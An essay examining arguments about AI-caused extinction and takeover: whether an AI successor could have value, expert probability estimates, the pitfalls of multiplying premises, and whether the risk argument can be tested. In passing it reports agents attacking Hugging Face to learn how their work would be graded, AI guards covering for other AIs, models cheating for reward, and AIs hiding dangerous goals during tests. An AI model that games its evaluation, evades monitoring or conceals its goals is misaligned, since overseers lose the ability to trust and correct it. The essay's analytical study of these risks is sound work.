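Some people think AIs are our natural heirs. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be our descendants in every way that matters. He thought competition would gradually push both human and machine minds towards whatever form worked best, so minds like ours today wouldn't last long in any case. But even if competition eventually erases the difference, the first minds to plan on a large scale might make choices that last. If they settled the galaxy, for example, who they were and what they wanted would matter a good deal.

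Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, expects AIs or AI-enhanced humans to succeed us. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: no organisation can decide on humanity's behalf to prevent it, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. Sutton suggests that we could think of these successors as our offspring and be proud of them.

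His four reasons are about what will happen, and would apply equally well to a successor that made nothing but paperclips. The rest of his case is the comparison with offspring. Parents accept that their children will hold different opinions and inherit the house, but they expect to be alive for most of their children's lives, and would not be proud of a child who killed them to inherit early.

The philosopher Nick Land offers a more direct reason for thinking that a successor's future would be worth something. He thinks any agent benefits from becoming more intelligent, whatever it wants, so an agent that pursues intelligence for its own sake should outdo one that uses it to make paperclips. In the long run, he expects, growing and learning would be the only final goals left.

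If true, this would rule out a universe of paperclips. But a company could give a stupid goal to a system with so much computing power that no wiser rival ever caught up. Growing intelligence also isn't clearly valuable if nobody experiences it. An unconscious machine that redesigned itself forever would fit Land's description and still be one of Yudkowsky's examples of a future missing something essential.

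In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano asked which AIs would be "good successors", meaning that it would be reasonable to hand the world over to them even though they didn't want what we want. A friendly alien species might qualify, but a paperclip maximiser wouldn't. If researchers identified a kind of AI that was clearly a good successor and easy to build, they could fall back on it if they failed to make one that shared our aims.

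It is hard to tell whether an AI really has hopes and fears. People may feel sympathy for an AI that talks about them, but developers can train a system to talk that way, and its training data includes many books by people who really had them.

### Pressman's estimate

In *Varieties of Doom* (2025), John David Pressman, a writer who builds experimental AI agents, tries to estimate the chance that an AI that outlived us would do anything worthwhile. He takes his standard from Yudkowsky, who said in an interview that a good future contains conscious beings who care about each other and are having fun. Pressman divides this standard into six traits and estimates how likely an AI successor is to have each one.

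| Trait | Estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is conscious | 80% | Language models seem to have some awareness of themselves |
| Has others to care about | 90% | Companies expect to run many AIs, and distances in space would separate their minds |
| Cares about them | 99% | Beings who want fun would want to have it together |
| Gets bored | 90% | Models get stuck repeating themselves, so a useful agent needs something to stop this |
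| Avoids wireheading | 80% | Cheating for reward causes trouble early, so developers must solve it to make useful agents |
| Keeps choosing new things to learn | 90% | Several successful experimental agents already do |

He multiplies the six estimates:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.46

He then lowers the result to about a third, because the list leaves out other things we might care about. He also considers a seventh trait, a sense of having free will, which he puts at 50 percent. Including it would lower the product to 0.23, but he doesn't think a future needs it to be valuable.

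Pressman is more hopeful than Yudkowsky was in 2009, partly because different neural networks trained on data about the same world seem to learn similar ways of representing it. He takes this as evidence against the idea that two AIs might have almost nothing in common with each other or with us. A commenter quotes an OpenAI employee who says that repeating the same training with a different random start gives a model a slightly different personality. Both can be true, and Pressman accepts that an AI could share our concepts and still have a very different goal.

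Pressman's multiplication is valid only if the traits are independent, and they probably aren't. He thinks an AI that relied mainly on searching through possible plans would be less likely to be conscious than one that relied mainly on a language model, and the first kind might well lack several of the other traits too. Without any assumption about how the traits are related, his figures imply only that the chance of having all six is between 29 and 80 percent. His final estimate of a third is near the bottom of that range.

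The dependence matters more for a second calculation. Pressman also multiplies the chances of each trait being absent, to estimate how likely we are to get a paperclip maximiser with nothing of value in it:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0000004

That is one chance in 2.5 million. But an AI can't care about others if it has no others to care about, so the third factor should be 1 instead of 0.01, which raises the chance to one in 25,000. If all the traits tend to disappear together, the chance could be as high as one in ten.

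Other commenters object that this calculation doesn't address Yudkowsky's claim that losing a single essential value could be enough to ruin the future. If all six traits are essential, the chance of a worthless future is the chance that at least one is missing, which is 1 − 0.46, or 54 percent. The same six guesses therefore imply that a worthless future is either more likely than not or almost impossible, depending on how many of the traits a worthwhile future needs.

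The traits are probably not all equally important. A universe without conscious beings may well have no value, but one full of conscious beings who cared about each other and never got bored would strike many people as pleasant. Much therefore depends on whether the AI will be conscious. Pressman estimates that it will be, but says it is too early to be sure. A commenter adds that even an AI that is conscious when it takes over might later remove its own consciousness if it didn't value it. It might have a reason to do so if it could do the same work with less energy by feeling nothing.

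The estimate for boredom also depends on how we define it. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase because each repetition makes the next one more likely. Developers can add a mechanism to break the loop, and Pressman regards human boredom as partly the same kind of mechanism. But this only prevents accidental repetition. The agent that spent 999,000 identical days had compared all its options and repeated the best one on purpose. Pressman allows for versions of boredom that we wouldn't value, but perhaps not enough.

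Another commenter imagines an AI society with every trait on the list. Its members are self-aware, cooperate, keep learning, never get stuck in loops and refuse to fool themselves with fake paperclips. They turn everything they can reach into real ones. If they enjoy the work and are kind to one another, this sounds more like a civilisation with a strange goal than a wasted universe. But true maximisers would dismantle a friend as soon as that meant more paperclips. The list includes caring about each other, but not what happens when this conflicts with the AIs' other goals.

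The estimates also describe AI successors in general, but the ones relevant here would have killed eight billion people, so they are probably not typical. Such an AI could still love others like itself, as many human conquerors did, but we should expect it to be less kind on average than an AI that let us live.

### Whether a good successor would justify the risk

Pressman uses his estimate to argue against a long pause in AI development. He imagines two buttons. The first is a thirty-year pause, with a 15 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills about 95 percent of people and permanently ends industrial civilisation. The second is building advanced AI, with a 10 percent chance that it kills everyone and leaves a successor whose future is 70 percent as valuable as ours would have been. He would press the second, but says he would press the first if the successor were a paperclip maximiser.

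With those numbers, however, the successor hardly affects the comparison. Pressing the second button is less likely to end our future, and it also kills fewer people on average, so it comes out ahead even if the AI makes nothing but paperclips. Pressman might still prefer the first if he thought the paperclips would spread to planets where somebody else could have lived. The successor's worth becomes important when AI is the more dangerous option. Let x be the chance that AI replaces us, and v the value of its future as a share of ours. If we count only the long-term future, building it is better than the pause when

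x × (1 − v) < 0.15

If v is 0.7, we should accept up to a 50 percent chance of being replaced. But Pressman gives only about a one-in-three chance that the successor would be valuable, so on average v is closer to 0.23, and the acceptable chance falls to about 19 percent. That is only a little more than the 15 percent we should accept if the successor were certain to be worthless, so the hope of a valuable successor justifies little extra risk unless we have a good reason to expect one.

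Anyone who hopes for a good successor also has a reason to wait. People who survive can study the candidates and hand the world over later, but nobody can reverse the decision once an AI has killed everyone. Suppose that our own future is worth 1, and that a particular AI has a one-in-three chance of producing a future worth 1.5 and otherwise produces nothing. Letting it replace us now is worth 0.5 on average. If we could first find out which kind it was and step aside only for the good kind, the average would be 1/3 × 1.5 + 2/3 × 1, or about 1.17. Even with Pressman's 15 percent chance of disaster while we waited, the average would be 0.99, nearly twice the value of replacement now.

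The case for waiting is weaker if a good successor would be vastly better than we are. With the same odds, replacing us immediately is better once a good successor's future is worth more than about 11 times ours. That figure isn't absurd if, as MacAskill thinks, we would achieve less than a tenth of what is possible. But the AI would have to come close to perfection in a third of cases, and MacAskill himself argues that almost nobody does.

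The option is also worth something only if people stay able to use it. MacAskill warns that a government could have an AI enforce its constitution forever, or that leaders who no longer aged could keep their power and opinions indefinitely. He would rather aim for "viatopia", his term for a society that can steer itself towards a nearly ideal future even if it doesn't yet know what that future is. Many moral views would flourish there, and people would make big decisions slowly. They might eventually decide to give way to AIs, but the AIs would have to persuade them first.

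### Killing people to make room

One commenter on *Value Is Fragile* considers a successor that has been proved better than us. In the commenter's example, God announces that he has another creation, far more moral than humanity, whose planet is about to be destroyed by a supernova, so he has given them permission to invade the Earth. The commenter would be the first to join the resistance, and asks who cares about moral superiority.

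Most of us would probably sympathise. We don't let a kinder family evict a less kind one, let alone kill it. People have a right not to be killed, even if something else could make better use of the space they occupy. But if the Earth were about to be destroyed whatever anyone did, building machines to carry on some of what we care about would take nothing from anybody, and it would be easy to want them to do well.

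In a 2025 article, the philosopher Émile Torres asks whether it would be so bad if a superintelligence caused our extinction. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. People can object to the dying, to there being no humans afterwards, or to both. Torres describes three main positions.

| Position | What it says about extinction | What a worthy successor would change |
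|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | It is bad only if the way it happens is bad | Nothing |
| Further-loss view | It also matters what the world loses afterwards | It might make up for some or all of the later loss |
| Pro-extinctionist view | A world without humans would be better in some way | For some supporters, it is the reason to want extinction |

On an equivalence view, if everyone freely decided not to have children and the last generation lived out its life in comfort, nothing bad would have happened. If an AI killed everyone, the harm would be what it did to those people, and nothing it made afterwards, whether paperclips or symphonies, could make that harm better or worse.

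Some pro-extinctionists think human life contains too much suffering, and others want superior beings to take our place. Torres also classes some hopes of creating a "posthuman" species, which are influential in the technology industry, as pro-extinctionist. A critic replies that this lumps together people with very different opinions, some of whom don't want humanity to disappear at all. But Torres expects nearly all pro-extinctionists to agree that murdering everyone on Earth would be extremely bad, and to prefer that humanity disappear peacefully.

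The worth of an AI successor matters most on a further-loss view, which holds that extinction would be bad for reasons beyond the deaths. How much it matters depends on what we think the world would lose. Even a very happy AI couldn't bring back human languages, families and unfinished projects for someone who minds losing them. But someone who wants as much good experience as possible might think that a galaxy of happy AIs would make up for everything except the deaths.

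On that view, the AI's future could even outweigh the deaths. Pressman cites Bostrom's estimate that the universe could support at least 10<sup>34</sup> years of human life. If each of the eight billion people alive today has 40 years left, killing them all would take away about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> years. An AI whose future was better than ours by one part in 10<sup>22</sup> would more than make up for that, if we only added up the years. Few people would accept that this made the killing permissible. Even MacAskill, who thinks the long-term future matters enormously, says that it can be wrong to choose the better of two outcomes.

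## How likely people think extinction is, and whether the argument can be tested

In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a recorded debate, the commentator Prakash Narayanan says the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2050 is "literally zero". Nate Soares puts the chance of this happening in less than a decade above 50 percent, and IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* reports that he hasn't paid into his retirement account for about ten years. Narayanan thinks AI will start improving itself within a year, so their disagreement has little to do with how fast they expect AI to improve.

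### The estimates and what they cover

Katja Grace has led four large surveys of AI researchers, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023 her team got answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question was about the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some gave very high figures.

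Grace ran the survey again in 2024. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives results from a December 2024 survey, probably the same one. The median estimate had risen to 10 percent, but a quarter of the researchers said 1 percent or less and another quarter said 25 percent or more.

Other estimates appear in the Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) and NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting events.

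| Who | What they were estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | 10% (median) |
| 89 superforecasters and other experts | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nine expert forecasters, 2023 | AI kills most of humanity by 2200 | 30.5% |
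| AI forecasters in a project called AIRO, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 | under 5% |
| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at Anthropic, 2026 | AI kills everyone within a decade | over 10% |
| Alex Turner, October 2026 | AI kills humanity within ten years | one in three |
| Nate Soares, 2026 | AI causes extinction in under a decade | above 50% |

Turner doubts that RL will produce agents that want reward, so a researcher can reject one route to disaster and still give a high overall estimate.

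Much of the spread in estimates comes from differences in what the questions ask. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what outcome could be similarly bad to extinction. A researcher who expects AIs to rule permanently over a comfortable humanity could reasonably give a high answer to the 2023 question without expecting anyone to die. If someone answers 10 percent with only AI takeovers in mind, and Ryan Greenblatt is right that about a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction, the implied chance of extinction is 2.5 percent. Pressman explains in *Varieties of Doom* that he avoided giving a single figure in public until he could separate several kinds of doom that he considers morally distinct. Prakash Narayanan's estimate of zero also depends on the definition of extinction, because he gives a 5 percent chance that everyone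 will have swapped their body for a silicon one by 2050.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns in a review of expert surveys that small changes in wording can greatly change the answers. In 2023, Grace's respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2116, even though the two questions seem to describe nearly the same thing.

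People may also be making different assumptions about what governments will do. Turner told his audience that the outcome "depends on what we do next". A commenter on Hanania's post suspects that some optimists already expect governments to ban or restrain the technology. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 40 percent chance of killing everyone if governments leave it alone and a 2 percent chance if they restrain it, and puts the chance of restraint at 80 percent. The forecaster's overall estimate is

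0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.02 ≈ 0.10

A government that took this figure as a reason to do nothing would raise the risk to 40 percent.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard University, the median audience member chose the range from 40 to 60 percent. The organisers had asked about "unimpeded" AI, which may have raised the answers, but people who attend an event about extinction are also probably more worried than most. Surveys of AI researchers may be biased toward lower estimates, since people who choose a career in AI tend to be optimistic about it.

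*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. The models learned from human writing, which contains many estimates of this risk, so their answers probably repeat those estimates and add little independent evidence.

Some alarming figures are for catastrophes, which can fall far short of extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI, and judged that 18 of them had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed a million people or cost $100 billion.

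### Whether the estimates mean anything

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called 10 percent "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview quoted by Harford, but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes such figures as spitballing by people with no framework for producing them. It also repeats a complaint by Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields where they expect the disaster to start. Marcus doesn't dismiss the warnings, however. He thinks Jacob Coxon exaggerated what AI will do soon, but found his account of the laboratories disconcerting and plausible.

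The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in The Irish Times that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", and so we learn little about the world from them. She suspects the superforecasters' low figures are closer to the truth. But if nobody can tell whether the chance is 0.4 percent or 30 percent, relying on the first figure would be as unwise as relying on the second.

There are better reasons to lean towards the low end. *red teaming existential risk from ai* points out that experts tend to overestimate risks from their own field, that forecasts become much less accurate as they reach further ahead, and that humans have never gone extinct before. The essay acknowledges that the last point is only mildly comforting, since any species able to look back on its history must have survived so far.

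### Multiplying the premises

Some people try to be more systematic by giving each premise a probability and multiplying, as Pressman did with the traits of a worthwhile successor. For three premises, the correct formula is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The second factor is the probability of B if A is true, and the third is the probability of C if both A and B are true. These conditions are easy to forget, and forgetting them can make the answer too low or too high.

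Suppose you are unsure whether future AIs will resemble the agents in the extinction argument. If they do, each of three premises has a 90 percent chance of being true, and if they don't, each has a 10 percent chance. You think both cases equally likely. Each premise on its own then has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying gives 12.5 percent. But the premises tend to be true or false together, so the real figure is

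(0.9<sup>3</sup> + 0.1<sup>3</sup>) / 2 = 0.365

This is almost three times as high. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AIs will misbehave badly and a 50 percent chance that people will fail to stop them. Multiplying these suggests a 25 percent chance of disaster. But if bad misbehaviour would alarm people so much that their chance of failure fell to 20 percent, the chance of disaster would be 10 percent.

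The result also depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. Five steps at 80 percent each give 33 percent. Someone who splits every step in two and again assigns 80 percent to each gets 11 percent, although the argument hasn't changed. The estimate will be too high if it omits a necessary step, and too low if it omits other routes to the same outcome. Critch and Tsimerman describe five kinds of route. If each independently had a 3 percent chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one did would be about 14 percent.

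Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, adds that we are usually unsure about the probabilities, and that one low probability is enough to make their product low. If three independent premises each have a true probability that is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent, the risk is below 1 percent in four of the eight combinations, 8.1 percent in three, and 73 percent in one. So the risk is probably small, as Bates concludes from his own model, but the average is 12.5 percent, and the average matters when deciding how much to spend on precautions.

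### The premises that divide the two sides

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI into premises and conclusions. They found 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and 87 optimistic ones, and paired each pessimistic conclusion with every optimistic one by a different speaker. In 82 percent of the pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. For arguments about jobs, the figure was 37 percent.

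The two sides mostly disagreed about what AI will be able to do and what would cause what, and rarely about present facts. This is mildly encouraging, because evidence can settle such questions more easily than disagreements about values. But the guests on one podcast aren't a fair sample of experts, and the language models had to supply many premises that speakers left unsaid. Human coders checked the results for thirty speakers.

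Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. He compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to run for a century or more without a bug, and an extinction would leave no second chance. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects AI to arrive gradually. He thinks advances will spread too fast for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, and that people will have AI assistants that block attempts at manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

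Yampolskiy and LeCun both consider extinction unacceptable. According to Koçak and colleagues, they disagree about, among other things, how fast AI will improve and whether we could recover from its failures. Yampolskiy's standard of a century of perfect software is far too strict if we can recover. But if a single failure could be final, LeCun's comparison with spam isn't reassuring, because every spam filter lets some spam through.

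LeCun also objects more directly to the idea that AI would take over, arguing in interviews that a wish to dominate doesn't come with intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees have it because they evolved in groups with a hierarchy, while orangutans, which mostly live alone, don't. We could therefore build very clever machines without it. He thinks there is a much greater danger that a few companies will control the AI systems through which everyone gets information, and he wants developers to release their models openly.

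The best reply is that power can be useful to an AI for some other goal, even if the AI has no wish to dominate anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face support this, since they did it to find out how their work would be marked, not to rule over anybody. The attack also counts against LeCun's hope that good AIs will protect us from bad ones, because none of the agents alerted a human. But nobody had given them that job, and an AI built as a guard might do better. The attack didn't show that agents would go on to seize permanent control, and LeCun could call it the kind of failure developers learn from.

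His worry about concentrated power may be justified even if extinction is a real danger. But someone who thinks a few companies are much more likely to gain too much control can still take a 1 percent chance of extinction seriously, since with eight billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths. The remedies can also conflict, because open models make it harder for one company to control everything but give a better model to the next person who runs something like ChaosGPT.

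### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, and over a similar length of time. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, because organisations have to change how they work and because people are cautious where mistakes have serious consequences. They distinguish intelligence from power, and think we should focus on limiting how much power we give AI, using familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and restricted access.

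They apply this to the paperclip maximiser. An AI would have to prove reliable at smaller jobs before anyone put it in charge of something important. An AI that took instructions far too literally would fail at those jobs and never get the important one.

This works well against an AI that takes instructions too literally, but less well against one that, like the imaginary office assistant, behaves well only while people can still stop it. Such an AI would pass every small test. Competing companies might also give an AI power before it had proved trustworthy.

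The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows a gap in the argument from slow adoption. Most of the activity in the attack came from a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so customers couldn't have prevented it by being cautious. Slow adoption gives much less protection if an AI can do harm while its developers are still testing it. But isolation and monitoring also failed, and these are the ordinary precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They could fairly say that the attack shows a need for better security rather than a new theory of superintelligence.

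### A mathematician's first look

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medalist, was asked to join the advisory panel of a new institute by Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received the same medal and was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers writes that he accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. Until recently he had worried more about climate change. He had also avoided the subject of AI risk because he feared where it would lead. If he came to believe there was a 30 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he wondered how he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that chance.

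Gowers sorts the debate into layers. The first is the objections that occur to people as soon as they hear the claim, the second is the usual answers, the third is the answers to those answers, and so on. He now thinks his objections belonged to the first layer. In January 2025, his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that month, but it was never released, probably because he had offered little that Yudkowsky hadn't heard many times.

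Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in their book with the example of Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human. They say that whether it "wants" to win depends on how you define the word. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that the question can't be dismissed this way, because whether an AI really wants things affects what it will do.

This objection has some merit. Stockfish will make almost any move that helps it win, but it has never acted to stop anyone from closing the laptop. Anyone who inferred from its play that it wants to win the way a human does would make bad predictions. But we can ask how widely a system pursues an outcome without first deciding whether it is conscious. Unlike Stockfish, OpenAI's agents acted outside their task when they attacked Hugging Face.

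Gowers doesn't argue for a particular view because he is "far too uncertain" to have one, but he hopes to nudge readers towards taking the problem seriously. He asks anyone who dismisses it for a first-layer reason to find out what the answers to that reason are. He also calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save an expected eight million lives or more. The figure is the same whether the probability starts at 1 percent or 50 percent, but it assumes that their work would lower the probability, which is hard to know when nobody can measure the risk.

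Other mathematicians are more certain. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) reports that 42 mathematician Fellows wrote to the society's president in September. Green thinks mathematicians can see, perhaps better than other scientists, that the speed of AI development is very worrying. They can judge well how quickly AI has improved at mathematics, but this doesn't make them experts on what a powerful AI would do to people.

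### Whether anyone could test the argument

Forecasters usually check a prediction by setting a deadline and waiting, which doesn't work if the prediction is that everyone will die. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, in *Extinction Risks from AI*, note that we shouldn't test the prediction by experiment unless we are already confident that the experiment is harmless. Even indirect experiments usually require more powerful AI, and building it increases the risk, if there is one. They therefore ask whether a mathematical model could help.

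"Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?" considers the hypothesis that almost any goal we could specify would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it far enough. The paper calls this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the rule in economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true, and examines only what a model would need to include to help us evaluate the usual argument for it.

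In their illustration, Bob tells Alice that her rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A model could leave out a lot and still help them settle this. But a model in which the Moon stands still can't help them judge Bob's argument, however accurate it is in other ways.

A model used to test the argument about AI must meet similar requirements. One premise of the argument is that we can't say exactly what we care about, so a model in which the agent chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" leaves out that difficulty. Another is that an AI would have reasons to take the world apart, so the agent must be able to change or dismantle nearly everything in the model. The model also needs an outcome that represents extinction, which a boat-racing game lacks even if the boat can crash. Finally, the agent must be able to get around its restrictions,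 for example by manipulating others, copying itself, breaking its restraints, or doing something its designer didn't foresee.

A proof also requires experts to find the agent's best strategy and show that it is the best. They can do this for simple puzzles and some versions of poker, but not for the real world or a realistic simulation of it. Each of the other requirements makes the model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be impossible to solve. The example with three rooms and a shutdown state is easy to solve exactly, but it contains no people for the agent to kill. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the dynamics of extinction might be invisible to current science, whether or not the danger is real.

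This makes it harder to prove either the whole argument or that we are safe, but people can still test the argument's parts. Kovarik and colleagues accept that a model too complicated for proofs could still be useful for experiments. Even experiments in CoinRun, a video game with no people in it, showed that training can produce a goal other than the intended one.

Critics say that people who expect extinction haven't provided enough evidence even for the individual parts of their argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on vague theory, parables and analogies. These three critics have a stake in the answer, since their own critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. A related complaint is that nothing could count against the argument, because its supporters treat an AI's bad behaviour as a warning and take good behaviour to mean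 that it is hiding something. METR's worry that better behaviour might only mean better concealment can sound like an example of this reasoning.

But both results can't be evidence for the same conclusion. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous goal. A dangerous model would behave well in a test 90 percent of the time, because it usually hides its goal, and a harmless one would behave well 98 percent of the time. If the model behaves well, the probability that it is dangerous falls to

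(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 0.19

If the AI behaves badly in the test, the probability rises to about 56 percent. So it is reasonable to be very worried by a bad result and only slightly reassured by a good one, but someone who isn't reassured at all by a good result isn't treating the test as evidence.

People who see no danger can make the same mistake. Shapira asked Prakash Narayanan whether an incident far more shocking than the attack on Hugging Face could change his mind. Narayanan answered that he expected much crazier things to happen and still ruled out the death of all humans.

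Several observations ought to change the minds of people on both sides.

| Disputed point | Evidence for the danger | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether training gives AIs the wrong goals | More capable models cheat more, even when developers reward only honest success | Outside testers can reliably tell which models have a deliberately planted secret goal, and find no such goal in ordinary models |
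| Whether AIs would seek power | Agents collect money, access or computing power that their tasks don't need | Agents leave such things alone even when they believe nobody is watching |
| Whether people could stop them | AIs that guard other AIs cover up for them | The guards raise the alarm, and people act in time |
| Whether failures stay small | Accidents kill more people as AIs gain independence | Accidents become rarer and cheaper as AIs gain independence |
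| Whether AIs would spare us | Agents sacrifice people in realistic tests to gain very little | Agents give up a good deal to protect people who are no use to them |

The row on accidents is the easiest to check. Harford describes a forecasting project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), that covers disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. Survivors of the smaller disasters could compare them with the forecasts, and we might learn something from them about the larger ones. We would learn less if the danger appears only once an AI is strong enough to take over, because until then an AI that meant to do so would have good reason to avoid causing accidents.
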